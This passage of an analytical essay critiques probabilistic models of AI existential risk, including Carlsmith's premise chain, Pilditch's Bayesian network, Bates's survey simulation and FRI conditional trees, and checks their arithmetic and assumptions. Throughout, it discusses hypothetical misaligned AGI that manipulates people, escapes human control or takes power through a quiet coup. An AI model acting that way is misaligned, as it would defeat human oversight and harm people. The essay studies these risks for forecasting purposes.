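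Another option is to report both views separately, as Barrett and Baum recommended for experts whose basic assumptions differ. A user who sees both 5% and 30% knows there is a conflict to resolve, which a single figure of 11% would hide. Lohn (2026) argues more broadly in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that risk analysts do not have to ask experts for probabilities, and recommends other tools for handling uncertainty about AI.

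One reader objected that the article relied on subjective probabilities and was vague about how an AI would cause a catastrophe. The economist Tyler Cowen wanted an actual mathematical model of AI risk, and the reader thought Cowen would expect it to represent the incentives of AI companies, regulators and thieves. A defender of the model replied that nobody estimates the chance of a war over Taiwan that way either. Analysts, the defender said, use war games and expert judgement for political questions and keep technical models for technical ones. That seems a fair defence of using judgement, but it doesn't explain how an AI would cause a catastrophe.

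### Lessons from a workshop

A workshop with fellows of PIBBSS, a research fellowship programme, tested whether people could answer the 2023 model's questions. The participants had trouble with several.

Carlsmith's third premise, that building aligned systems is much harder than building attractive but misaligned ones, leaves open whether aligned systems also exist. A careful company might have an aligned system while a reckless rival deploys a misaligned one. To estimate the chance of serious damage, the participants therefore had to average over worlds where aligned AI helps with defence, worlds where every system is misaligned, and worlds where one system improves too quickly for anyone to respond. Several participants wanted to split the premise into the chance that someone builds misaligned systems and the difficulty of building aligned ones.

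The fourth premise requires $1 trillion of damage before a takeover. That threshold suits an AI that attacks openly, but it poorly suits one that gains power through manipulation or receives it legally. A quiet coup might cause no measurable damage until it was complete. Someone who pictures a quiet coup could therefore give this premise a low probability while thinking a takeover likely, and the chain would understate that person's estimate of the risk. The participants also wondered whether money spent on defence should count towards the trillion.

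They found "advanced capabilities" too vague and suggested measurable skills such as hacking or spreading propaganda. The order in which AIs acquire abilities might also matter. An AI that understood its situation before it could plan well might try to manipulate people and get caught, which would serve as a warning. An AI with dangerous technical skills but little understanding or ability to plan might still design and release a biological weapon.

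Forecasts of AGI were little help with the first premise because, under some definitions, an AGI could lack the long-term planning that Carlsmith requires of an APS system. Researchers also disagree about which will come first. This may partly explain the gap between the superforecasters' answers on APS systems and on AGI.

The participants also found it hard to separate takeover from *structural* risks, in which rapid technological or social change leads to catastrophe without any AI seeking power. The 2021 map covered some of these in its loss-of-control branch, including damage caused by competition between people. The team built the 2023 model around Carlsmith's chain, which provided usable numbers but left out that branch.

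Finally, the participants recommended weighting the inside and outside views equally, which would give the outside view more influence than it had by default in the model. One of their reasons was that financial markets were not behaving as if transformative AI were near. Equal weights would lower the estimate when the outside view is more sceptical than the inside view, but in the example above they would raise it from 11% to 17.5%.

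### The unfinished elicitation

The MTAIR team expected confusion over terms, so before asking experts for probabilities, they wanted to find out whether the experts meant the same things by the same words. A forecast date for HLMI is of little use if each expert imagines a different machine. The team adapted *pile sorting*, a method from anthropology. A participant sorts cards with AI safety terms into groups, explains the choices aloud and adds cards for anything missing. The researchers can then compare the groupings to see where participants understand the subject differently.

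When the team described this plan at the end of the post series, they had tried it among themselves but not with outside experts. They had not worked out how to summarize the results, or how to decide who counts as an expert on questions that range from evolutionary biology to machine learning. Leading researchers also had little time to spare. The team thought the map might be more valuable than any numbers they could add to it.

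The 2022 report describes software that can accept probability estimates, and the 2023 model used answers that Carlsmith's reviewers had already given. The team does not appear to have published a version of the full map with probabilities from experts.

The labour involved was one obstacle to extending the map. In the preface to a 2025 thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer credits the team with proving that formal models of these arguments were possible, "even if arduously manual", and sets out to automate the work.

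## A complete Bayesian network with every probability stated

*Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration* presents a much smaller network than the MTAIR team's map and states every probability, whereas the MTAIR team left most of theirs blank. The essay, which is also the source of the feasibility-and-incentive example in the first section, appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in November 2022 as *AI X-Risk: Integrating on the Shoulders of Giants*. Pilditch, who wrote it, models inference problems professionally and disclaims any expertise in AI. In *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, Pilditch (2024) later warned that decision-makers are turning to language models for help with uncertain decisions before anyone understands how well the models handle them.

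The network estimates the probability that a misaligned AGI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. Here, "AGI" means a general AI capable enough that misaligned goals and escape from human control are real concerns.

### Means, motive and opportunity

Pilditch took the network's layout from research on legal reasoning, which breaks the question of guilt into parts, such as whether a suspect had the means, motive and opportunity to commit a crime. Pilditch applied these categories to an AGI and added existence, because nobody has built an AGI yet, and incentive, because people would have to want to build and deploy one.

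Five of the eleven nodes have no parents. Each has a single probability, which rises linearly to the value shown for 2070.

| Starting node | Meaning | 2070 value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viable design | Someone has a design for an AGI that plans and is strategically aware | 65% | Carlsmith |
| Feasible build | Computing power and other resources are sufficient and affordable | 65% | Forecast by Ajeya Cotra |
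| Opacity | The people deploying the AGI can't recognize its dangerous features | 50% | Pilditch's judgement |
| Susceptible system | The system it runs in gives access to enough "levers" for a catastrophe | 20% | Pilditch's judgement |
| System blindness | The people deploying it don't understand that system well enough to spot misuse | 40% | Pilditch's judgement |

The other six nodes depend on these five and on each other.

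| Category | Node | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Means | The AGI has enough power to cause a catastrophe | 100% with a viable design and a susceptible system, otherwise 0% |
| Motive | It has a misaligned goal | With a viable design, 80% if there is system blindness and 60% if not; otherwise 0% |
| Opportunity | It can get around human control | The same as for motive |
| Incentive | People want to build and deploy it | 80% if its features are opaque; otherwise 1% to 80%, as shown below |
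| Existence | Someone builds it | With a viable design and a feasible build, 95% if there is an incentive and 50% if not; otherwise 0% |
| Outcome | It causes a catastrophe | With means, motive, opportunity and existence, 95% if there is an incentive and 10% if not; otherwise 0% |

When people can see the AGI's features, their incentive depends on what they see:

| What people see | With the power to cause a catastrophe | Without that power |
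|---|---|---|
| Misaligned and uncontrollable | 1% | 1% |
| Misaligned but controllable | 60% | 70% |
| Aligned but uncontrollable | 30% | 70% |
| Aligned and controllable | 70% | 80% |

In Pilditch's model, people can inspect an AGI before deciding whether to build it. Pilditch means that they can learn from near misses with earlier, weaker systems.

The six conditional tables have 68 rows in total. Of these, 43 must have probability zero, because an AGI without a viable design can't have goals and an AGI that nobody builds can't cause a catastrophe. The network therefore needs 30 numbers, one for each of the other 25 rows and five starting values. A single table covering every combination of the eleven yes-or-no variables would need 2,047.

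The essay colour-codes each conditional probability to show whether it comes from logic, earlier analyses or the author's guess. The guesses are "plausible placeholders" that experts have yet to examine. The two 65% figures, the 80% for incentive and the 95% for the outcome come from earlier work, the last two from Carlsmith. The essay also cites Carlsmith for the view that an AGI of this kind would probably have misaligned goals, but the 60% and 80% in the motive row are not his estimates. Nearly everything else is a placeholder, including three of the five starting values.

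### The 2070 result by hand

Software usually does the arithmetic for a network of this size, but a person can do it here in four steps, because a catastrophe requires so many nodes to be true that most branches can be ignored. The calculation below uses the essay's central values but isn't in the essay.

**Can anyone build the AGI?** It needs a viable design and a feasible build: 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.4225.

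**Does it have the means?** Given a viable design, this depends only on whether the system is susceptible: 0.4225 × 0.20 = 0.0845.

**Does it have both motive and opportunity?** System blindness affects both, so the probability of having both must be calculated separately with and without it. The probability is 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 with blindness and 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 without it. The weighted average is 0.40 × 0.64 + 0.60 × 0.36 = 0.472, which reduces the running total to 0.0845 × 0.472 = 0.0399.

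**Does someone build it, and does it cause a catastrophe?** All three dangers are present by this point, so the probability that people have an incentive to build it depends on opacity. It is 80% if they can't see the dangers and 1% if they can.

- Opaque: 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.732
- Transparent: 0.01 × 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.059

The two cases are equally likely, so the average is 0.395. The final answer is 0.0399 × 0.395 = 0.0158, or about 1.58%.

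Pilditch reports 1.68%, with a standard deviation of 1.25 percentage points, from a simulation that runs the network 10,000 times for each year, drawing inputs from distributions around the central values. This result is slightly higher than 1.58%, possibly because a probability can't go below zero. For example, if an input averages 1% with a standard deviation of five points, removing the negative draws raises its average above 1%.

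The same network also gives the probability that someone builds an AGI by 2070. Calculated by hand, it is 32.2%, close to the published 31.6%. Dividing the 1.58% overall risk of catastrophe by 32.2% gives a 4.9% risk if someone builds an AGI, compared with the published 5.3%. For 2100, the simulation gives a 6.5% risk of catastrophe overall and 11.2% if someone has built an AGI.

The network also allows reasoning backwards from an outcome. Pilditch suggests asking which warning signs would probably have preceded a catastrophe, but leaves the question for later. With the model's central values, learning that a catastrophe had occurred would raise the probability that the people who deployed the AGI could not see its dangers from 50% to 93%.

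### What the shared parents change

A reader who saw only the overall probability of each node might multiply them. Those probabilities are 13% for means, 44.2% each for motive and opportunity, 32.2% for existence and 65.8% for incentive. The last one implies a 65.9% chance of catastrophe once the other four conditions hold (0.658 × 0.95 + 0.342 × 0.10). Then:

0.13 × 0.442 × 0.442 × 0.322 × 0.659 = 0.0054

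This gives 0.54%, about a third of the correct answer. Most of the error comes from viable design, a parent of four nodes. The naive product multiplies by its 65% four times instead of once, which makes the result 3.6 times too low. System blindness is also a shared parent, but it accounts for only 2%, because it changes motive and opportunity by just 20 points each.

Incentive works in the opposite direction. Its overall probability is 65.8%, but it falls to 40.5% when the AGI is powerful, misaligned and uncontrollable, because people recognize this half of the time. Ignoring this link would make the estimate about a quarter too high. The two errors partly cancel, and it would be hard to guess which is larger without a calculation.

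Jackson and colleagues name conditional dependence as one of the main reasons to use Bayesian networks for AI risk, and the gap between 0.54% and 1.58% supports them. The gap fits less well with Pilditch's presentation of the method as a cure for "wildly overconfident" predictions made by multiplying a chain of probabilities. Carlsmith also multiplies a chain of probabilities, but his are already conditional, so he does not make this mistake. The network's estimate is lower than his 5% because its inputs are lower, even though its structure raises the estimate.

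### Borrowed numbers that changed meaning

The four inputs from earlier work answer different questions in the network from the ones they originally answered.

The two 65% figures distort the result most. Carlsmith gave a single probability of 65% to the claim that building APS systems would be both possible and financially feasible by 2070. Cotra's model, one of the sources he consulted, gave transformative AI a more than 65% chance of being developed by that date, a figure that already assumed developers would have both the hardware and a working design. The network gives design and feasibility 65% each and treats them as independent, so the chance of both is 42%. If their joint probability were 65%, as Carlsmith intended, the risk of catastrophe would be 2.4% instead of 1.58%.

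The 80% for incentive has a similar but milder problem. Carlsmith stopped at 80% mainly because planning and strategic awareness might turn out to be less useful than they seem, but he also listed the danger of such systems as a reason developers might prefer other kinds. The network uses his 80% for cases in which people see no danger, then lowers it further when they do. Raising the figure for opaque systems to 95% would bring the result to 1.8%.

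The 95% for the outcome comes from Carlsmith's sixth premise, that the permanent disempowerment of humanity would be an existential catastrophe. In the network, it is the probability that an AGI with means, motive and opportunity causes such a catastrophe. Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises, to which he gave 65% and 40%, are closer to this. Those numbers can't simply replace the 95%, because the network already accounts for whether the AGI is powerful enough and can escape control. But Carlsmith's confidence about what counts as a catastrophe is not evidence that a capable, misaligned AGI would succeed in causing one. Halving the 95% would nearly halve the result, to 0.85%.

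The essay describes its results as "optimally derived" from its assumptions. This is true of the arithmetic, because Bayesian inference guarantees that the outputs are consistent with the inputs. But the calculation doesn't reveal when an input was taken from an answer to a different question.

### Which inputs drive the result

Pilditch proposed to find out later which unknowns matter most. The hand calculation can be repeated in only a few minutes, changing one starting value at a time and keeping the others fixed. The middle column below shows the effect of moving each starting value by one standard deviation, which the essay sets at 14.16 points for all five. The last column shows the effect of moving each from impossible to certain.

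| Input | Central value | Catastrophe risk, one standard deviation down and up | Catastrophe risk, input at 0% and 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptible system | 20% | 0.5% to 2.7% | 0% to 7.9% |
| Opacity | 50% | 1.2% to 2.0% | 0.23% to 2.9% |
| Viable design | 65% | 1.2% to 1.9% | 0% to 2.4% |
| Feasible build | 65% | 1.2% to 1.9% | 0% to 2.4% |
| System blindness | 40% | 1.4% to 1.7% | 1.2% to 2.1% |

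The probability of the susceptible system matters most. Its central value is the lowest of the five, and the risk is proportional to it, so raising it from 20% to 50% raises the risk from 1.58% to 3.9%. The essay treats 50% as a plausible high estimate, within two standard deviations of the centre. Making this change and also counting the 65% only once gives 6.1%, which is more than Carlsmith's original 5%.

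This node also has one of the vaguest definitions. It combines the type of system an AGI would run in, such as a military or commercial one, with how well that system connects to others, such as power stations and logistics hubs. Pilditch mentions arguments that the world's systems are already highly susceptible and that shocks and warning shots will lead countries to separate their networks. Pilditch strongly recommends more research on this input, and the sensitivity results support this recommendation.

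They don't support another of its recommendations, which is to research whether people would build an AGI without an incentive. The essay gives this a probability of 50%. Changing that number from 30% to 70% raises the probability that someone builds an AGI from 29% to 36%, but raises the risk of catastrophe only from 1.5% to 1.6%. Similarly, fourteen of the sixteen rows in the incentive table have no effect on the risk of catastrophe, because a catastrophe requires an AGI that is powerful, misaligned and uncontrollable, and only two rows describe one.

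One of those two rows is the 1% chance that people want such an AGI when they can see what it is. The justification is a rhetorical question: if it won't do what I want and I can't control it, "why would I want it?" That reasoning is sensible for a single cautious developer. Carlsmith was less confident, because he expected competition and uneven caution to lead some developers to deploy systems they knew might be misaligned. In the network, a single group makes the decision. If twenty developers each had an independent 1% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one would is 18%. Using that figure in the network gives a catastrophe risk of 1.9%.

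If this placeholder were 50%, the risk would be 2.4%, and the chance that a catastrophe involved hidden dangers would fall from 93% to 61%. The placeholder therefore largely determines whether catastrophes in the model come almost entirely from deceived developers or often from reckless ones too. That affects the choice of remedy, because better tools for inspecting AI systems would help deceived developers but do little to stop reckless ones.

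### Timing inputs that events have overtaken

In the simulation, the chance that someone builds an AGI by 2043 is 5.6%. This is low even compared with forecasts in the network's own sources. Alongside Cotra's forecast, Carlsmith had listed an April 2021 median of 54% from the forecasting platform Metaculus for machines matching human intelligence by 2040. Most of the difference comes from assuming that the probabilities of design and feasibility each rise in a straight line from zero in 2022 to 65% in 2070. Each then reaches 28% by 2043, and the chance of having both is only 8%.

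In a 2023 version of *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration*, Pilditch conceded that the feasibility inputs had probably risen since the release of newer GPT models, and reported only the risk given that someone builds an AGI. The inputs look far more dated now. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

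A more cautious group also gives earlier dates for AGI than the network. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed a panel of experts in April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, assuming they do, a 25% chance that this happens by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these gives roughly 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, compared with the network's 5.6% by 2043 and 32% by 2070. The definitions of AGI differ, but hardly by enough to explain the gap.

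Jackson and colleagues see updating on new evidence as the other main advantage of Bayesian networks, and this network is easy to update. Setting both design and feasibility to 100% raises the catastrophe risk from 1.58% to 3.7%. This is still below the 4.9% risk given that someone builds an AGI, because people may choose not to build one even if they can. So even a reader who is certain that AGI is possible gets a low figure, which must be due to the other guesses. If that reader also thinks a susceptible system is 50% likely and is sure that the dangers will be opaque, the risk rises to 17%.

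But the 3.7% also combines an early AGI with values for opacity, susceptibility and blindness that the essay meant for 2070. According to the essay, all three rise over time because AI designs and the systems around them will become more complex and harder to understand. This rise is why the published risk given an AGI roughly doubles between 2070 and 2100. All three values would be lower in 2028, so the network would give a *lower* risk for an AGI that arrived then than for one that arrived decades later. Yet an early arrival also leaves less time to develop tools for inspecting AI systems, and Lifland and colleagues expect an AI researcher in 2027 and say that companies are not on track to align it. To represent this, the network would need an arrow from the arrival date to how well people understand the AGI. For such questions of timing, Pilditch recommends a *dynamic* Bayesian network,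 which repeats the nodes for each period and lets events in one period affect the next.

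## Simulating uncertain inputs and testing the structure

Simulating uncertain inputs barely changed the result of Pilditch's network. Bates, an economist who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum as Froolow, reported a much larger effect in a 2022 study. Multiplying the average answers to a survey gave an 18.7% risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AGI. When Bates simulated the uncertainty in those answers, the headline figure fell to 1.6%.

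Bates wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that put the risk at 15% and said a figure such as 3% would change its direction. The essay later won $25,000 in another contest. Schukraft cautioned in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

### A method borrowed from astronomy

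The method comes from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018), which examines why we see no other civilizations in a galaxy with so many stars. Astronomers estimate the number of detectable civilizations, N, by multiplying seven factors, such as the fraction of habitable planets on which life arises. Some of these factors are uncertain by many orders of magnitude.

In a simplified example from Sandberg and colleagues, nine factors are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Multiplying the nine midpoints gives each star a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a civilization, so the expected number of civilizations, N, is about 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. The probability that a galaxy is empty is roughly e^(−N), which is practically zero when N is 100. But when they drew the factors at random, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time, because a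 few low draws are enough to make N tiny.

They then collected published estimates of the real factors, picked one at random for each factor and multiplied them. After many repetitions, N had a mean of 53 million and a median of 100, but 30% of the results were below one. Lumina, which makes the Analytica software, rebuilt this model in *Where is everybody?* and blamed the paradox on the "Flaw of Averages", the mistake of ignoring uncertainty.

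### Forty-two answers, mixed at random

Bates surveyed readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, LessWrong and the blog Astral Codex Ten about a series of steps based on Carlsmith's premises. The questions assumed that someone had invented AGI, and an extra step excluded catastrophes that people deliberately cause with AGI. Of the 42 people who replied, 14 described themselves as at least marginally expert.

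| Step, given the earlier ones | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AGI gets the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
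| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product | 18.7% | 29.6% |

The averages in the table are *geometric means of odds*. To calculate one, Bates converted each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplied the n odds together, took the nth root and converted the result back into a probability. This method gives extreme answers a lot of influence. The simple average of 1% and 50% is 25.5%, but the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to only 9%. Answers of 0% and 100% have no usable odds, so Bates changed them to 1% and 99%.

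The simulation ran 5,000 times. For each of the six questions, a run picked one person's answer at random, and it then multiplied the six answers. A run could therefore combine a pessimist's view of alignment with an optimist's view of disempowerment. Low answers affect the product more than high ones. If four answers are 60% and the fifth is 10%, the product is at most 1.3%, even if the sixth is 100%.

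About half of the runs gave a risk below 3%, and around 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. The simple mean of the runs was 9.65%, and the geometric mean of their odds gave the headline figure of 1.6%. Bates concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

### The mean and the median

A smaller example shows why these averages differ so much. Suppose a catastrophe requires two independent premises, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. Multiplying them gives three possible levels of risk:

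- 0.01, with probability 25%
- 0.09, with probability 50%
- 0.81, with probability 25%

The median is 0.09, but the mean is 0.25, the product of the two averages of 0.5. The geometric mean of the odds is about 0.125.

If 400 planets faced these risks in these proportions, we should expect one catastrophe among the 100 safest planets, 18 among the 200 in the middle and 81 among the 100 most dangerous, for a total of 100, or 25%. If a perfect safeguard used up 15% of a planet's value, adopting it everywhere would lose the equivalent of 60 planets and save 100. Someone who used the median risk of 9% would reject it. A decision based on expected value has to use the mean, because the mean risk times the number of planets gives the expected number of catastrophes.

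The 1.6% can't be the probability of catastrophe in Bates's simulation, because the 5% of runs with a risk of at least 50% by themselves add at least 2.5 percentage points to that probability.

The geometric mean of odds is easier to justify when several forecasters answer the same question, and it has done well in large tests of that kind. But Bates described the 5,000 results as worlds we might live in, and the probability of an event across possible worlds is the simple mean. In reply to critics, Bates defended the geometric mean as a reasonable default but accepted that there was also a case for the simple mean. Bates added that the whole distribution mattered more than any single number.

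### Where the fall came from

Prompted by a commenter's question, Bates multiplied the simple averages of the answers and got 9.74%. The simulation's simple mean was 9.65%, so mixing the answers at random had hardly changed the estimate. The large fall came from using the geometric mean of odds at different stages. Bates got 18.7% by taking this mean of the answers to each question before multiplying, and 1.6% by multiplying first and taking the mean at the end.

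The fall also depended on a few extreme answers. When Bates removed the highest and lowest tenths of the answers to each question, the headline figure rose to about 7%. Bates acknowledged this as an important limitation.

The result about empty galaxies does not have this problem, because Sandberg and colleagues wanted the probability that N is below one, and a wide spread makes very low values of N more likely. Bates quotes an illustration by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which God flips a coin and creates either ten billion alien civilizations or none. The average is five billion, but nobody should be surprised to see none. If the coin instead decided between a 3% and a 33% risk of catastrophe, the overall risk would be the average, 18%.

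### Answers that move together

For two uncertain probabilities x and y:

mean of xy = (mean of x) × (mean of y) + covariance of x and y

The *covariance* is positive if x and y tend to be high together and zero if they are independent. In the example with two premises, if both were always high together or low together, the risk would be 0.81 or 0.01, with a mean of 0.41. If one were always high when the other was low, the risk would always be 0.09.

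Mixing different people's answers removes this dependence, as it did for the divided panel in the first section, but the difference is much larger with six steps. One commenter imagined a forecaster who gives every step 10% and another who gives every step 99%. The average of their two totals is 47%, but mixing their answers gives a mean of 2.6%.

Bates agreed that this was the strongest objection to the study, but found only modest correlations between the survey answers and thought the conclusion would survive. Multiplying each respondent's own six answers raised the geometric mean of odds from 1.6% to 2.3%, which Bates considered tolerable when the uncertainty covers orders of magnitude. But it also raised the simple mean from 9.65% to about 17.3%, slightly above the Future Fund's 15%. (The comparison is rough, because some people skipped questions.)

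Whether to keep each person's answers together depends on why those answers are correlated. If people expect both alignment and containment to be easy because they expect slow progress, the link may be real and the model should keep it. If they are generally optimistic, mixing answers from different people could remove a bias.

### Finding out which world we live in

Knowing the spread of possible risks is useful if someone can learn more before acting. Bates compared this to buying a house in a neighbourhood where houses have a 10% chance of fire each year. A builder then tells the owner that houses wired by a certain electrician have a 50% chance and the others 1%. The average risk has not changed, but the owner now has a reason to find out who wired the house.

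To find the equivalent question for AI, Bates compared the inputs in runs with a risk below 3% and runs with a risk above 35%. The most useful question was whether a misaligned AGI could disempower humanity, which Bates calls containment. Low-risk runs tended to give this a probability below about 50%. The step about deliberate misuse also separated low-risk from high-risk runs well, but a low answer there is not reassuring, because it means that people probably would order an AI to cause a catastrophe. In the conclusion, Bates instead names the difficulty of alignment as the best *early* sign.

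Experts and other respondents also differed most on containment. This difference explains a little more than half of the gap between the full survey's product of 18.7% and the experts' 29.6%, since replacing the full survey's 57.0% for containment with the experts' 75.9% raises its product to 24.9%. Bates's claim that it explains almost all of the gap is too strong.

The house analogy is imperfect because the electrician either wired the house or did not, whereas the survey measures how people's opinions differ. One commenter described a person who thinks a coin flip in 2040 will decide our survival, and another who thinks alignment is either very easy or nearly impossible but doesn't know which. Both would answer 50%, but research could reduce only the second person's uncertainty. The survey therefore shows where opinions diverge, but not whether research would settle the matter.

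### The Analytica replication

In *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, the team behind the Analytica model tested the same effect with Carlsmith's own six probabilities. They put a *logit-normal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the odds follows a bell curve, around each probability and gradually widened all six distributions.

The median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%, but the mean fell only slightly because a few very high results offset the many low ones. The mean would have stayed level if the team had fixed the mean of each input instead of the median. The team concluded that the fall in risk is an illusion for anyone asking how likely a catastrophe is. They treated the six inputs as independent, though they doubted this.

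The model can also use the spread of answers from Carlsmith's reviewers. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* gives several figures for this, which come from different settings:

| Estimates selected | Spread added? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All the available sets | No | Median among reviewers of 9.15% |
| Median of all reviewers | Yes | 10% chance that the risk exceeds 17%, and 5% that it exceeds 27% |
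| A selection of reviewers, not named | Yes | 50% chance that the risk is below 1%, and 10% that it exceeds 15% |

The article's percentages for the spread in risk are shares of simulated results, which combine the six inputs independently. The article describes them as shares of experts, for example that about 10% of experts put the risk above 17%. At least two of the twelve actual reviewers (a sixth) put the overall risk above 27%, compared with 5% of the simulated results.

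### When survival needs several things to go right

The effect on the median reverses if survival, rather than catastrophe, requires several conditions to hold. Suppose humanity must solve two problems to survive, and the chance of solving each is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The probability of survival then has a median of 9% and a mean of 25%, so the risk of catastrophe has a median of 91% and a mean of 75%. If each chance were fixed at 0.5, the median and mean risk would both be 75%, so the uncertainty raises the median risk and again leaves the mean unchanged.

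This reversal requires a different claim about the world, such as Soares's view that many things must go right for humanity to survive. Rewording the premises is not enough, although *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* seems to suggest that it is. A person who is unsure whether a premise has a 10% or a 90% chance of being true is equally unsure about its negation, so the three possible levels of risk stay at 1%, 9% and 81%.

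The team thought modellers should be uncertain about this choice too. Treating survival as a conjunction may leave out the possibility that humanity muddles through without a plan, as it has with earlier threats. But if many groups can build a dangerous AI and any one of them could cause a catastrophe, safety may require all of them to be careful.

Several critics raised the multiple-stage objection against Bates's study. Bates had tested a version with four steps instead of six, which produced somewhat fewer very low results and changed the headline figure little. That version still assumed that every remaining step was necessary for catastrophe. Bates agreed that the structure needed a separate study and narrowed some of the essay's claims to the kind of catastrophe it models.

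### A race between alignment and catastrophe

In that second study, an entry in Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest, Bates examined what happens if the order of events is uncertain. Bates compared Carlsmith's model to a race with one runner, in which the only question is whether the AI clears every hurdle. In reality, other runners could finish first. If researchers solve alignment completely before an AI causes a catastrophe, or if a nuclear war or pandemic destroys civilization first, the AI catastrophe never happens.

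The median respondent expected a catastrophe, if one happened, between 2054 and 2057, and a solution to alignment in 2060. A model that used only these medians would always put the solution after the catastrophe, even though about a fifth of respondents expected alignment to be solved first.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose an AI catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening unless researchers solve alignment first. The catastrophe would come in 2040 or 2060, and the solution in 2050 or 2070, with equal and independent chances. If we use only the average dates, the solution comes ten years too late and the risk stays at 10%. But in one case out of four, the solution comes in 2050, before a catastrophe in 2060, so the risk is 7.5%.

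Bates kept the probability of each step fixed at its average and drew only the dates at random. Allowing for different orders of events cut the risk from an out-of-control AI by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%. Inventing AGI in 2070 instead of 2024 roughly halved the risk because researchers had longer to work on alignment. Allowing for different orders made less difference when AGI arrived early, so using forecasts of AGI within a few years would make the one-third reduction smaller.

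The fall overstates the gain in safety, because in some runs another disaster happened first. Some of the fall may also be double counted, since a respondent who expected researchers to solve alignment in time might already have given a lower probability of catastrophe, which the race would then lower again. Bates also assumed that a single breakthrough would remove all the risk, but acknowledged that progress might come in stages.

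### Changing numbers and changing structure

The two studies and the replication make it possible to compare several kinds of change, using simple means throughout:

| Change | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|
| Widen Carlsmith's six inputs independently | 5% | About 5% |
| Mix survey answers at random instead of multiplying their averages | 9.74% | 9.65% |
| Keep each respondent's answers together instead of mixing them | 9.65% | About 17.3% |
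| Let alignment or another disaster come before an AI catastrophe | 9.8% | 6.7% |

How someone should bet changes if the model lets the inputs depend on each other or lets events happen in a different order, but not if it only adds independent spread around the inputs.

Bates argued that researchers had spent too much effort refining numbers and too little examining structure. A search for models with both a clear structure and probabilities had found only Carlsmith's and ten reviews of it. The race supports more work on structure, but changing one important number had at least as large an effect. The race lowered the risk by about a third, while using the experts' answer on containment raises the survey's product by a third.

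Whether the model assumes that catastrophe or survival requires the conjunction can matter far more. In the examples with two conditions, this choice changes the mean risk from 25% to 75% with the same uncertain inputs. One critic proposed building several models and averaging their results, weighted by how much people trust each one. Someone 80% confident that catastrophe requires the conjunction, and 20% confident that survival does, would then put the risk at 0.80 × 25% + 0.20 × 75% = 35%.

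## Conditional trees built with experts and forecasters

Most of the models so far start with a list of premises and ask people how likely each one is. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) instead first asked people which future events would change their minds about AI risk, then measured how informative each event would be. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the study, which ran from May 2022 to October 2023.

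A *conditional tree* is a simplified Bayesian network. Each node is an event that may or may not happen, and each link gives the factor by which that event multiplies the probability of what follows. In a hypothetical example from McCaslin and colleagues, vaccination halves a person's chance of infection from 10% to 5%, and exposure to the disease then multiplies it by 3.5, to 17.5%.

McCaslin and colleagues let interviewees name any event that would change their estimate, so the trees are argument networks whose links need not be causal.

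Every tree ends in the same question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The answer is yes if the world's population falls below 5,000 at any time before 2100, with AI as a direct or proximate cause. This is narrower than the existential catastrophe in Carlsmith's argument, because it excludes a world in which AI systems permanently rule over billions of living people.

### From an interview to a tree

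McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts, most of them with experience in AI safety or governance, and three superforecasters. They found the experts through their funders and contacts. Thirteen of the 21 put the risk of extinction above 10%, while the median expert in an earlier FRI tournament had put it at 3%.

Each interview took about an hour. The interviewer asked for the person's probability of extinction, then asked which event by 2030 would raise it most. The event had to be at least 10% likely. After several minutes of suggestions, the interviewee chose the best one, or combined several with AND or OR, and estimated the probability of extinction if it happened. By default, the interviewee then repeated this for 2050 and 2070, looking for a stronger sign of danger each time. FRI offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

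One interviewee's path ran through three events. The first was a "warning shot" in which AI locks many people out of an important part of life, for example by blacklisting them, and society responds badly. The second was a lethal accident or war caused by AI systems, again with a poor response. In the third, nobody has built an aligned AGI by 2070.

FRI's question writers then had to turn these ideas into questions with definite answers. For the first event, any one of the following by 2030 is enough:

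- AI systems keep 1% of a country's people from using all or a significant part of their money for a year, or lock domestic owners out of assets worth 0.5% of GDP for as long.
- They keep 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from taking part in a national election.
- They restrict the movement of more than 3% of a country's residents for three months.
- They restrict legal uses of the internet for more than 10% of the population for three months.
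- They legally bar more than 5% of citizens from certain housing or jobs for a year.

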